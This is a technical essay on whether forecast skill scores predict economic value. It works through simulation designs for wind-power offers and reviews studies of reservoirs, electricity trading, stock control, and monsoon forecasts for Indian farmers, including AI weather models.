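The first three faults can reduce skill by the same amount but have very different costs. The table shows the average daily cost to a producer who loses 4 on each surplus MWh and 16 on each missing MWh. These are the same losses as in the earlier wind example, where the best offer was the 20% quantile. Skill is the improvement in CRPS over the long-run distribution.

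| Forecast | Standard deviation of error | Skill | Offers the stated 20% quantile | Offers the stated mean | Corrects the faults, then offers the 20% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12 | 0.40 | 67.2 | 95.7 | 67.2 |
| Less information | 16 | 0.20 | 89.6 | 127.7 | 89.6 |
| 10 MWh too low | 12 | 0.20 | 85.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| 10 MWh too high | 12 | 0.20 | 95.2 | 187.2 | 67.2 |
| Spread 2.58 times too wide | 12 | 0.20 | 105.5 | 95.7 | 67.2 |

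The four faulty forecasts have the same skill, but a producer who offers the mean pays 67 with one of them and 187 with another. This producer normally offers too much, so a forecast that is too low offsets the mistake. The producer pays less with the low forecast than with the faultless one, which has twice the skill. A user who can correct the faults is harmed only by missing information, which no correction can restore.

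Many simulations create forecasts by adding a random error to the actual outcome, with a single setting for the size of the error. Suppose the forecast is the farm's actual output plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 15. The forecasts then vary more than the output, with a standard deviation of 25 instead of 20, and the high forecasts are too high on average. When the forecast is 140, the expected output is only 125.6.

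A user who allows for this has a remaining error of 12, the same as with the faultless forecast in the table, while one who doesn't has an error of 15 and pays 84 instead of 67.2. More noise therefore removes information and makes the forecasts too extreme, so the analyst can't tell which caused a loss. A common calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem, because output still falls below the stated 20% quantile on 20% of days.

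*Forecast families* (Rougé, Peñuela and Pianosi, 2023) rejects additive noise for a related reason. It cites *Generating Synthetic Streamflow Forecasts with Specified Precision* (Lamontagne and Stedinger, 2018), which criticises several published generators for producing unrealistic results.

### Methods for generating forecasts

With hidden signal plus noise, the analyst first draws what the forecaster can see, then adds the unseen part to produce the outcome. The five wind components work this way. *Forecast-skill-based simulation of streamflow forecasts* similarly uses a coefficient to set how much of the variability in river flow the forecast explains.

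If the outcomes come from a historical record, the analyst has to work backwards from each outcome to a plausible signal. For normal variables this is simple. Let *R*² be the share of variance that the forecaster can explain, and let *Y* be the actual output. The signal is then

*R*²(*Y* − 100) + noise, where the noise has variance 400*R*²(1 − *R*²).

For an *R*² of 0.64, the analyst multiplies the output's deviation from 100 by 0.64 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.6. A forecast with a mean of 100 plus this signal and a standard deviation of 12 has the same quality as one based on seeing the first two components. Multiplying the deviation by 0.64 prevents the excessively high and low forecasts that adding noise alone would produce.

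The martingale model of forecast evolution extends this idea to forecasts that change as the date approaches. Each revision has an expected value of zero given what the forecaster already knows, because the forecast should already include any change the forecaster could predict. If the forecaster learns the first four wind components one day at a time, the standard deviation of the error falls from 20 to 16, 12, 8 and finally 4. These revisions matter when a user can wait or change a plan.

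In *Complex relationship between seasonal streamflow forecast skill and value in reservoir operations*, Turner, Bennett and colleagues (2017) used the model to generate 1,000 forecasts for each of four Australian rivers, drawing the error setting evenly between 0 and 1. They warn that a setting of 1 has no physical meaning and doesn't represent a forecast of the long-run average. They found that the link between skill and value depended on the reservoir's purpose.

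Another method combines a perfect forecast with the long-run average, but a weighted average of the two can reveal the outcome. In the icy road example, where ice forms on 30% of days, a weight of 0.2 on the actual outcome gives a probability of 0.44 on icy days and 0.24 on all others. Anyone who studied the record would soon learn that 0.44 means certain ice. A safer version gives the perfect forecast on a random 20% of days and a probability of 0.3 on the rest. This forecast is calibrated and has a Brier skill score of 0.2.

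Rougé and colleagues blend the outcome with a real forecast instead. If *X* is the outcome and *F*₀ the original forecast, the improved forecast is

*F* = (1 − *k*)*X* + *kF*₀.

Every error shrinks by the factor *k*, while the timing of the errors and the correlations between them stay the same. With the original forecast as the reference, the skill score is 1 − *k* for the CRPS and 1 − *k*² for the mean squared error. The method therefore gives realistic errors at any chosen level of skill. But every forecast in the family is too high or too low on the same occasions as the original, and any miscalibration in the outcomes' ranks within the ensemble remains. The blend also contains the outcome, so it is unsuitable for testing users who learn to correct a forecast from its past errors.

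The study applied the method to seasonal weather forecasts for a two-reservoir system in south-west England. A skill gain of 0.2 had almost no value when the operator gave balanced weight to stored water and pumping costs, but clear value under three of the other four sets of preferences.

Analysts can also perturb or resample real ensembles. In *Synthetic Ensemble Forecasts*, Brodeur, Taylor and colleagues (2025) take the river flow over a period of up to 15 days and pick one of the 30 periods in the record with the most similar flow. They then scale the ensemble forecast issued for the chosen period by the ratio of the two flows. They exclude the forecast from the same day because reusing it would not produce a new forecast.

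One study tested its synthetic forecast generator by running a reservoir model once with the real forecasts and many times with synthetic ones, then checking whether the real run looked like a random draw from the synthetic runs. This test is useful for any method of generating synthetic forecasts. An earlier generator had reproduced the forecasts' statistics reasonably well, but its weaknesses appeared when its forecasts were used in the reservoir model.

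The analyst can control dependence with a copula, which describes how quantities vary together, separately from the distribution of each. For example, the analyst can draw correlated normal variables for the hours of a day, convert each to a probability, and look up the corresponding quantile in that hour's forecast. Changing the correlations alters the trajectories but not the hourly distributions.

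Shuffling existing samples has the same effect. The traffic study generated 100 scenarios of demand on seven roads over 15 minutes, then shuffled the values for each road and minute separately. Keeping the original order improved the Brier score by 8.75% for forecasts of unusually high total demand. The individual distributions were the same, so this improvement came from the dependence alone.

### A published design for hydropower

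Cassagnole, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of the quality of hydrological forecasts on the management and revenue*, tested 16 synthetic forecasting systems on ten model reservoirs in south-eastern France. The systems combined four types of fault with four levels of spread. Each produced daily forecasts with 50 members for the following seven days, based on actual flows from 2005 to 2008.

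For the system without deliberate bias, the simulation drew a probability uniformly between 0 and 1 for each day and placed a log-normal forecast distribution so that the actual flow fell at that quantile. Over many days, the actual flow therefore fell at all quantiles of the forecast distribution equally often.

To create overestimates, they raised the probability to a power above 1, which made it smaller, so the actual flow tended to fall near the bottom of the forecast. To create underestimates, they used a power below 1. For a fourth system, which they call underdispersed, they forced low flows into the bottom tenth of the forecast and high flows into the top tenth. Finally, they reordered the members to copy the day-to-day patterns in the French utility EDF's operational forecasts.

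An optimisation model used the mean of each forecast to plan a week of electricity production. The simulation followed the plan for 24 hours with the actual inflow, updated the reservoir level and repeated the process the next day.

| System, at the largest spread | Median bias in forecast flow | Median loss of revenue compared with perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | +37% | about 3% |
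| Underestimation | −18% | about 1.5% |
| Underdispersion | −11.5% | about 1% |

The unbiased system came closest to the revenue from perfect forecasts. Overestimates did the most harm because the operator emptied the reservoir to make room for water that never came, leaving too little to run at full capacity when electricity was expensive. Underestimates kept the reservoir too full, so unexpected water forced the plant to run at poor times or spilled over the dam. In some catchments, the systems that underestimated high flows led to up to about 80% more spilled water than perfect forecasts.

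The forecasts ranked similarly by revenue and by bias and CRPS, so skill was a good guide to value for this operator. However, the design doesn't fully separate the faults. Increasing the spread also increased the bias, so either could have caused the losses at high spread. The operator used only the forecast mean, so a wrong spread could do harm only by changing the mean. The loss from the underdispersed system therefore came from errors on low and high flows, and the study doesn't measure what a correct spread would be worth to someone who plans for uncertainty. Because it used only one decision rule, it also can't show whether a less capable operator would rank the forecasts differently.

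### A specimen design for wind offers

The wind farm can serve as a complete experiment with the following factors.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of forecast error | 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 |
| Bias | −10, 0, +10 |
| Stated spread divided by true spread | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Costs of surplus and shortage | 4 and 16, 10 and 10, 16 and 4 |
| Decision rule | Six rules |

The first three factors give 45 forecasts. With three sets of costs and six rules, there are 810 combinations.

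One producer offers the best quantile of the forecast without correcting it. A second first corrects the forecast's bias and spread, using 1,000 earlier days that don't count in the results. A third always offers the mean. A fourth has a usual offer, which is the best fixed offer without a forecast (83.2 MWh with costs of 4 and 16), and moves only halfway from it to the recommended offer.

The last two producers offer the best quantile until the forecast misses three times in a row. They then make the usual offer for 30 days before trying the forecast again. One counts a shortage as a miss, and the other counts an error of more than 10 MWh in the forecast mean. Mayes and Livezey (2006), in *Value of climate forecasts in simple decision-making process*, proposed studying users who abandon a forecast for a while after several failures.

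The number of days to simulate depends on the smallest difference in cost that matters. With costs of 4 and 16, an optimal producer pays on average 22.4 a day less when the standard deviation of the forecast error is 12 than when it is 16. The daily difference in cost has a standard deviation of about 67 if the simulation tests both forecasts on the same daily outputs, and about 93 if it draws separate random outputs for each.

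The standard error of the average difference is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of days. If a difference of 1 a day matters and the analyst wants a standard error of 0.25, the paired comparison needs about 71,000 days, while the unpaired one needs about 137,000 for each forecast. Two hundred runs of 365 days give 73,000 days, which is enough for the paired comparison.

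Separate runs are better than one long run because the days aren't independent for a producer who sometimes stops using the forecast. The analyst calculates the average difference within each run, then divides the standard deviation of these 200 averages by the square root of 200 to get the standard error. Analysts can rarely do this with historical data. The traffic study resampled its test days 50,000 times to estimate the uncertainty, but it still had only seven different days.

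The cost formula from the earlier wind example provides a check on the code. With costs of 4 and 16, a bias of *b*, a true standard deviation of *s* and a stated spread *c* times too wide, the 20% quantile lies

*z* = *b*/*s* − 0.84*c*

standard deviations above the true mean. For a producer who offers the forecast mean, *z* is simply *b*/*s*. Inserting *z* in the formula gives the exact average cost for every one of the 45 forecasts.

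For the faultless forecast with an *s* of 12, the exact cost is 67.2 and the standard error over 73,000 days is about 0.21, so the simulated average should fall within about 0.4 of the exact cost 95% of the time. Among hundreds of combinations, some will miss by more than two standard errors, and many may miss in the same direction because they use the same outputs. A miss of five standard errors almost certainly means a mistake in the code. Once the code passes, the analyst can replace the normal distribution with a bounded, skewed one, like that of real wind power.

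Hourly offers can't show the harm from wrong dependence between hours, so shuffling the trajectories should leave the producer's cost unchanged, which is another useful check on the code. Measuring the harm requires a second decision problem, such as choosing a battery size.

### Results for users who respond differently

For calibrated forecasts and costs of 4 and 16, one can work out the long-run relative value for each producer without simulation.

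| Skill | Best quantile | Mean | Moves halfway | Stops after three shortages | Stops after three large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

In this example, relative value equals skill for the optimal producer because both the cost and the CRPS are proportional to the standard deviation of the error. The two need not be equal in other settings.

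The results for the producers who stop depend on how often they see a miss. If misses are independent and have probability *p*, the average time until three occur in a row is

1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ days.

An offer at the 20% quantile leads to a shortage on 20% of days, however skilful the forecast is. The producer who counts shortages therefore uses the forecast for an average of 155 days before each 30-day break, or 84% of the time, at every level of skill.

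As skill rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of a miss for the producer who counts large errors falls from 53% to about 1%, and the share of days on which this producer uses the forecast rises from 29% to almost 100%. Higher skill makes each use of the forecast more valuable and also makes use more frequent. A simulation that starts with every producer trusting the forecast will slightly overstate these long-run values unless the analyst discards an initial period.

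### Patterns that support or undermine skill as a guide

Skill is a good guide to value if value rises with skill under every decision rule and set of costs, and if forecasts with equal skill have about equal value. The calibrated forecasts in the table meet the first condition. Even then, skill indicates which forecast is more valuable, but not how much more valuable. Raising skill from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.08 to relative value for the producer who moves halfway, and 0.31 for the one who stops after large errors.

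The comparison of biased and badly spread forecasts fails the second condition, since the forecasts have equal skill but very different costs. It also shows that the effect of a fault depends on the decision rule. Removing a bias of −10 from a forecast with an error of 12 saves a producer who offers the stated quantile about 18 a day, but costs one who offers the mean about 29. In Hirsch and Ziel's simulations, exaggerated spread could similarly raise profits under a faulty trading rule.

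The clearest evidence against using skill as a guide to value would be a user who gets less value as calibrated forecasts become more informative. None of these wind producers gets less value, but the road user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.15 and a trigger of 0.5 does worse with forecast B than with A. An experiment should therefore include a yes-or-no decision with a wrong trigger as well as wind offers.

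To summarise results for many forecasts, the analyst can follow Falezza (2026), *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, and calculate the share of all pairs in which the more accurate forecast leads to less revenue. A share near zero means that the accuracy score is a reliable way to choose between forecasts, while a share near one half means that it is little better than tossing a coin. The analyst should calculate this share separately for each decision rule, because an average over many sensible users can hide a reversal for one group. Pairs whose values differ by less than about two standard errors are weak evidence for or against the score.

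### Errors that can produce a false result

Forecasts look too good if the analyst tunes them on the outcomes used for testing. Their advantage then usually shrinks when the simulation draws new outcomes. With costs of 4 and 16, no producer can average less than 5.60 times the standard deviation of the error, so a clearly lower average cost means information about the outcome has leaked into the forecast or the rule. Falezza found such a leak in a model of day-ahead electricity prices that used reserve prices from the same day. Removing those prices raised the average percentage error from 11% to 39%. Turner and colleagues guarded against the problem by fitting both the forecasts and the rules that ignored forecasts with five years of data left out at a time.

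A weak reference strategy makes even a forecast with no information look valuable. Offering the long-run mean costs the wind producer 159.6 a day, while the best fixed offer costs 112. If the long-run mean offer were the reference, an optimal producer who received only the long-run distribution would appear to save 47.6 a day. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem by optimising the reservoir rules that served as their reference. Their forecast-based scheme used the same estimates of the long-term cost of each storage level as those rules, so any difference in performance should come from the forecast rather than from better planning.

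A conclusion may also depend on the particular costs the analyst chose. If surplus and shortage both cost 10, the best offer is the median, which equals the mean for a normal distribution, so offering the mean is no longer a mistake. A ranking that changes after a modest change in costs is a warning sign. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* reports such a change for some cities in southern Europe. A physics-based weather model was better when protection was cheap relative to the loss, and a machine-learning model was better when protection cost more.

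Rare events need much longer simulations. An event with a probability of 1% occurs about 37 times in ten years of daily data, and that count varies by about 16% from one simulated decade to another. If removing two or three events changes the ranking, the simulation contains too few events. The analyst can simulate more days, or generate extra days with a high risk of the event and give them less weight in the average.

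A simulation may include thousands of decisions, but a real user may face only a few. Mayes and Livezey point out that someone who uses a seasonal forecast may decide only once a year, and so can lose money even when the standard calculation shows a gain. A wind producer who acts optimally on a forecast with a skill of 0.2 saves an average of 22.4 per decision compared with the best fixed offer. Over ten decisions, however, the producer has a roughly 18% chance of being worse off with the forecast. The analyst should therefore report the range of results over a realistic number of decisions as well as the long-run average.

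Finally, the simulated user may have information that a real user could not have. An early version of the traffic controller used a forecast that required the full vehicle count for a minute that had not yet ended. One way to detect this problem is to delay every input until a real user would have it and see whether the advantage disappears. Cassagnole and colleagues gave their operator the actual electricity prices, which isolates the effect of the inflow forecasts but makes planning easier than in practice.

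The opposite problem is a user with almost no choices. Seven of the nine junctions in the traffic study had only one effective signal setting, so no forecast could improve the decision there. If perfect foresight brings no gain, the analyst should check which actions are available before attributing the result to the forecast. A simulation also needs a case in which foresight should change the action, like the traffic study's constructed test. Without one, a finding of no value may only mean that the code doesn't use the forecast.

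## What studies of real decisions have found

Applied studies use real prices, river flows or harvests instead of invented examples such as the wind farm or icy road. Most still assume a rule for how people decide. The main exceptions below are studies of Indian farmers, which recorded what the farmers did.

### Reservoirs with and without slack

Turner and colleagues tested their synthetic forecasts on hypothetical reservoirs fed by the four Australian rivers. A simulated operator used each forecast to plan releases and revised the plan as new forecasts arrived. They measured a forecast's value as the improvement over optimised rules that ignored forecasts. More skilful forecasts clearly improved results when the operator aimed to hold the water at a target level, but did not necessarily help when the aim was to meet a target demand for water.

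Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the water in storage. Suppose a town uses 50 units a month and its reservoir holds 500. The operator delivers 50 units whether the forecast inflow for next month is 20 or 40, so the forecast doesn't affect the decision. An operator who must keep the level constant has to release as much water as flows in. If this operator releases 20 units because of the forecast and 40 arrive, the reservoir ends up with 20 units too much water, however much it held before.

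The town's operator needs a good forecast when the reservoir is nearly empty. Suppose 60 units remain, 20 more will arrive over the next two months, and the town wants 100 over that period. The operator has to cut deliveries by 20. If the harm grows with the square of the shortage, two monthly cuts of 10 cause 200 units of harm, while a single cut of 20 causes 400. An operator who expects an inflow of 40 makes no cut in the first month and has to cut 20 in the second. The forecast error doubles the harm, although the same error would have made no difference if the reservoir had been full.

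Average skill over all months is therefore a poor guide to a forecast's value for water supply. Turner and colleagues recommend resampling the record to check how consistently a forecast performs, because nobody can know in advance whether it will do well in the next severe drought. In Cassagnole and colleagues' hydropower simulation, where the operator used the inflow forecast to plan each week's production, ranking the forecasts by revenue gave a similar order to ranking them by skill.

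### When to buy electricity in France

Dorrington, Finney and Palmer (2020), in *Beyond skill scores*, studied a buyer who needs electricity for a particular day next month. The buyer can either pay the month-ahead price on the last day of the current month or wait and pay the spot price on the day before delivery. The month-ahead price is the same for every day of the month. Many French homes have electric heating, so cold weather raises demand and the spot price.

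The study used actual prices and demand from 2010 to 2018 but assumed a rule for the buyer's decisions. Under this rule, the buyer converts a temperature forecast into a demand forecast, buys ahead if predicted demand exceeds a threshold, and otherwise waits. Compared with always waiting, perfect temperature forecasts would have saved €1 to €3 per MWh, or about 2.5% to 4.5% of the cost.

The first threshold was normal demand for the time of year. Buyers who bought a fixed amount of electricity and used only forecasts for the first 15 days made 15% of the possible saving over the year, and 40% to 80% in winter. But buyers who used only forecasts for more than 15 days ahead generally did no better than a buyer who always waited, and often did worse.

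A threshold of normal demand is too low because month-ahead electricity costs more on average than spot electricity. Buying ahead saves money only when demand is high enough to push the spot price above the month-ahead price. Dorrington and colleagues therefore tried a second threshold, 54.4 GWh above normal, which demand exceeds on a third of days. With this threshold, using forecasts beyond 15 days achieved 10% to 15% of the possible saving, whereas the same forecasts had no value or negative value with the first threshold.

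The higher threshold also protects the buyer from weak forecasts. Suppose predicted demand has a correlation of only 0.2 with actual demand, both are normally distributed, and the predictions vary no more than this correlation justifies. Predicted demand is then above normal on half of days but above the higher threshold on only about 2%. A buyer with the lower threshold pays the month-ahead premium on half of days based on very little information, while one with the higher threshold nearly always waits. The averages of real ensembles, which have few members, vary more than this, but the buyer still acts on them less often with the higher threshold.

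The long-range forecasts looked less useful by standard measures. Judged by root mean squared error and the CRPS, they stopped being better than a forecast of normal temperatures somewhere between days 15 and 20. An ordinary cost-loss calculation, with a ratio of 0.65 taken from the price data, showed no value by day 15. Dorrington and colleagues point out that this calculation treats all high-demand days alike, whereas extreme demand has a larger effect on prices. A forecast that identifies a few of the most expensive days can therefore save money even if the calculation shows no value.

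How often a forecasting centre issues its forecasts also mattered. Dorrington and colleagues compared two ECMWF systems, one issued twice a week and one monthly, with an American system issued weekly. The three had similar skill at the same lead time, but the monthly system never saved the buyer money because its latest forecast was already about four weeks old on the day of the decision. With the twice-weekly system, forecasts beyond 15 days added nothing to the shorter-range ones. With the weekly system, buyers who ignored the longer range saved less than half as much as those who used it. A skill score for a fixed lead time doesn't measure the skill of the latest forecast available on the day the user must decide.

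The study's error bars understate the uncertainty in the long-range saving of 10% to 15%. Dorrington and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual days as if they were independent, but neighbouring days have similar weather and all days in a month have the same month-ahead price. They also assumed a simple rule that used only the average of each ensemble, so a trader with a better rule might save more.

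### More accurate price forecasts without higher profits

In *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, Nitka and Weron (2023) asked whether a better way of combining price forecasts would earn a battery owner more. They simulated 554 days of trading on the German day-ahead market, from June 2019 to December 2020. The owner used quantiles of the forecast as price limits for buying and selling, following the original version of the rule that Hirsch and Ziel later criticised.

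One method of combining forecasts gave every model the same weight. The other, called CRPS learning, gave more weight to the models that had done best so far, separately for each part of the price distribution. One combination that used CRPS learning had a significantly better CRPS than every other combination, but the same set of models produced more profit with equal weights. Across the sets of models, CRPS learning mostly reduced profit, especially when the owner set strict price limits.

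Larger gains in accuracy did come with higher profits. Neural networks that could predict skewed price distributions gave better combined forecasts than networks restricted to normal distributions, and they also earned more on average. Nitka and Weron suggest that CRPS learning failed to raise profits because, although it improved most of the distribution, it did worse than equal weights at the lowest few percentiles. This may have reduced profits when prices fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, although they say that cause and effect are hard to separate.

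Their profit scale makes the forecasts look better than they were. It runs from the worst possible trades, which would have lost €21,425, to perfect foresight, which would have earned €13,587. The simulated profits ranged from 80% to 96% on this scale, but an owner who bought at hour 3 and sold at hour 19 every day would have earned €8,048, or 84%. Measured against this fixed strategy, the best result has a relative value of about 0.75 and the worst is negative. This comparison slightly understates the forecasts' value because Nitka and Weron chose the two fixed hours with hindsight.

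The study also emphasises that CRPS learning takes about 500 times as much computing as equal weights, but this matters little in practice because it still took less than 20 seconds on a laptop. The lack of extra profit matters more, but it applies to one trading rule, and Hirsch and Ziel showed that this rule can penalise a correct forecast.

Price forecasts helped wind producers in a similar study, but again the usual score did not identify the most profitable forecast. Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron (2023), in *Trading on short-term path forecasts of intraday electricity prices. Part II*, simulated producers in four German grid zones. Each producer sold its expected output a day ahead. When a new wind forecast showed a surplus or shortage, the producer had to trade the difference during the last three hours before delivery. The producer used the price forecasts only to choose when to make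 this trade.

The assumed rule used price trajectories to set a limit that changed every 15 minutes. The producer traded as soon as the market reached the limit, or at the last available price if it never did. The table compares three forecasting methods over 200 days. The last column gives the range of each producer's results across the four zones, on a scale from the worst possible timing (0%) to the best (100%).

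| Forecasting method | Energy score, daytime | Energy score, other hours | Variogram score of order 1, daytime | Trading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with modelled dependence | 8.46 | 6.67 | 25.47 | 65.4–67.3% |
| Quantile regression with modelled dependence | 9.33 | 7.02 | 37.05 | 61.2–63.3% |
| Point forecast plus past error paths | 6.21 | 5.17 | 37.72 | 60.5–63.8% |

The point forecast with past errors had by far the best energy score, but the neural network earned more in every zone. Always trading at a fixed time, or spreading the trade evenly, achieved about 50%. The most profitable method had the best variogram score at order 1, but the point forecast with past errors had the best at order 0.5. Marcjasz and colleagues note that nobody knows the best order in advance.

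The scores and the trading rule depend on different features of the trajectories. A producer with a surplus needs to know how high the price is likely to go before delivery, and one with a shortage needs to know how low. A method can therefore predict most of the path well and still set a poor limit. The euro amounts are probably too high because the simulation ignored transaction costs and assumed that the producer's trades didn't move prices, but these assumptions don't favour any method over the others.

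### Stock and the errors that add up

In stock control, unsold goods usually remain available the next day, so one day's forecast error can offset another's. If a shop's deliveries take four days to arrive, the shop has to cover total demand over those four days, and errors in the daily forecasts matter only if they make the forecast of that total wrong.

Suppose a shop is stocking up for four days and has two forecasts of daily demand. The first has independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The second is more accurate for each day, with an error standard deviation of 8, but its error is the same on all four days. The first forecast's errors partly cancel, so the error in its four-day total has a standard deviation of 20, compared with 32 for the second. To be 95% sure of meeting demand, the shop needs about 33 items of safety stock with the first forecast and 53 with the second.

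Fixed case sizes can also prevent a more accurate forecast from changing an order. If the supplier sells only in cases of 24, a shop that needs 130 items and one that needs 140 both order six cases, so correcting the forecast from 130 to 140 has no value for that order. Over many orders, some corrections will change the number of cases, and all of the benefit comes from those.

### Farmers who received a monsoon forecast

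In 2022, Burlig, Jina and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about five farmers from each of 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India (*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, 2025). Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast of when the monsoon's continuous rain would begin, about 40 days in advance. Farmers in another 100 villages received no forecast, and those in the remaining 50 received an offer of insurance instead.

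Before giving out the forecast, the researchers asked farmers when they expected the monsoon. Some expected it up to four weeks earlier than others. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so farmers who expect one tend to invest more. The forecast, which proved accurate, was for an average date. This was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news for those who had expected an early one.

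The next table compares farmers who received the forecast with farmers who had held similar expectations but lived in villages without it. The land figures come from *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised evaluations.

| Farmer's earlier expectation | Change in farm investment, in standard deviations | Change in land cultivated |
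|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | −0.08 | −22% |
| Close to the forecast date | No change | No change |
| Late monsoon | +0.31 | +21% |

The fall in investment among farmers who had expected an early monsoon could be due to chance, but the difference between them and farmers who had expected a late one is clear. On average, the forecast moved farmers' beliefs 26% closer to the actual date. Food consumption per person rose by 7%, and an overall welfare index rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both increases are only just statistically significant.

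The effects on profit are harder to interpret, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July. J-PAL gives imprecise estimates of a $493 rise in farm profits for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and a $341 fall for those who had expected an early one. The second group responded sensibly to a correct forecast, yet apparently earned less from farming than similar farmers without it. Their other businesses earned about $80 more, which would offset only part of the fall. The estimates may be too noisy, or the farmers may have accepted lower profits in return for less risk. Burlig and colleagues calculated the improvement in welfare for all the farmers together, so their result doesn't show whether this group gained.

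The trial compared one forecast with no forecast, so it can't show whether greater skill would have brought more value. The forecast was also right in the year of the trial, but in tests on past years it was right only about 73% of the time. If a farmer gained 100 from a correct forecast and lost 100 from a wrong one, the average gain at that rate would be only 46.

Two observational studies come closer to testing the link between skill and use. In *Forecasting Profitability*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) compared farmers across areas of India where the government's monsoon forecast differs in skill. Farmers responded more strongly where the forecast had more skill, and not at all where it had none, which suggests that they took its track record into account. In *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, which covers migration as well as investment, Rosenzweig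 and Udry (2019) found that workers' movements and rural wages also responded to the forecast in areas where it was accurate.

Farmers who used skilful forecasts had higher average profits, but their profits also varied more. The forecasts would therefore be worth less than the rise in average profit to a farmer who dislikes risk. Rosenzweig and Udry also estimated that farmers invest only about a third of the amount that would maximise expected profit. This could be a mistake, or it could reflect caution or a lack of credit.

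The later study estimates that accurate forecasts throughout India would be worth tens of billions of rupees to farmers and wage workers. The responses to forecasts come from observed behaviour, but the total comes from a model of farming and migration. Areas with skilful forecasts may differ from other areas in ways that affect how farmers respond, so this is weaker evidence for the effect of skill than a trial that randomly assigned better and worse forecasts would provide.

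### AI weather models and planting decisions

In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues tested how well six AI weather models and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted when the monsoon would arrive in different parts of India. They defined its arrival by local rainfall that would matter to farmers. They measured the average error in days and also counted misses and false alarms, because a farmer who plants long before the continuous rains may lose the crop.

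For forecasts of the monsoon's onset date up to 15 days ahead, most models' average error in the main monsoon region was about two days smaller than that of the historical average date. No model was best on every measure in every region. The AI model FuXi did well on other measures, but it sometimes predicted no monsoon onset for the whole summer.

A farmer can't choose between forecasts on average error alone. Suppose one forecast is always six days late, and another is exactly right four years out of five and 30 days too early in the fifth. Both have an average error of six days. A farmer who plants on the forecast date loses a little of the growing season each year with the first forecast, but may lose a whole crop every five years with the second. Masiwal and colleagues measured the errors that matter for this choice but didn't assign costs to them or simulate a planting rule, so their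 results don't show how much each model is worth to a farmer.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, compared forecasts with what farmers already know. In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the monsoon arrives in the week after 26 June, counting all years. For a farmer who is still waiting for it on 26 June, the chance is 42%, because the years when it had already come are excluded.

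Suppose an AI model gives a 25% probability that the monsoon will arrive that week, and it does. The model scores much better than the historical figure of 9%, but a farmer who replaced a well-founded estimate of 42% with the model's 25% would have been worse informed. If farmers take forecasts at face value, the forecasts should be compared with what the farmers already know. By that standard, the AI models on their own were not good enough to send to farmers more than a week ahead.

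Aitken and colleagues combined two AI models with historical probabilities of monsoon onset, updated for the fact that the monsoon had not yet arrived. One week ahead, the combined forecast's Brier score was about 25% better than that of the fixed historical probabilities, but only about 15% better than that of the updated ones. Part of the improvement over the fixed probabilities therefore came from knowing that the monsoon had not yet arrived, which farmers could see for themselves.

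In 2025 an Indian government programme sent the combined forecasts to 38 million farmers. The forecasts were skilful even though an unusual pause interrupted the monsoon's advance that year. But in seven of the areas studied, the rains began before any forecast was sent. Aitken and colleagues reasonably excluded these areas when measuring the model's skill, but the forecasts could not help farmers there decide when to plant.

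The evaluation of the 2025 programme measured the forecasts' skill, not the farmers' response. Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions, because one season's profits depend heavily on luck and a cautious farmer may rightly choose a lower expected profit. This argument holds only if farmers understand the forecast and choose well. The neighbour on the icy road changes decisions after switching from forecast A to forecast B, and pays more as a result. When people use forecasts sub-optimally, a change in their decisions shows that the forecast influenced them, but it may not have helped them.

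Economic comparisons of AI and physics-based weather models have also assumed a rule for how the user decides. The better model depended on the user's costs both in Raeth and Ludwig's study of frost protection and in the study of weather extremes in European cities.

### Conditions that recur

The studies differ in what they observed, and few of them varied skill while recording how real people responded.

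| Decision and study | User's behaviour | Relation between skill and value |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir releases (Turner and colleagues) | Assumed | Strong for a target level, unreliable for a target demand |
| Electricity purchases (Dorrington and colleagues) | Assumed | Long-range forecasts saved money only with the higher trigger |
| Battery trading (Nitka and Weron) | Assumed | Large differences in accuracy carried over to profit, but small ones did not |
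| Balancing wind power (Marcjasz and colleagues) | Assumed | The best energy score did not bring the best result |
| Farm investment (Burlig and colleagues) | Observed in a randomised trial | An accurate forecast raised welfare, but skill did not vary |
| Farm investment (Rosenzweig and Udry) | Observed without random assignment | Farmers responded more where skill was higher |
| Monsoon forecasts (Aitken and colleagues) | Not observed | The study measured skill but not value |

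A better forecast can add value only when it changes the user's action:

extra value = share of decisions that change × average gain from each change.

An analyst comparing two forecasts can count the decisions that differ before calculating any profits. Suppose two price forecasts lead to the same trades on 95 days out of 100, and the better one earns €10 more on each of the other five. The average gain is €0.50 a day, all of it from those five days. The difference in CRPS over all 100 days may be a poor measure of that gain. In the monsoon trial, farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast didn't change their investments, however accurate the forecast was.

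Forecasts change a smaller share of decisions when the decision-maker has slack. A water supplier has slack when its reservoir is full, and a shop has slack when it has to round up its orders. The value of a forecast then comes mostly from the few occasions when the slack runs out, which makes it hard to estimate from a short record.

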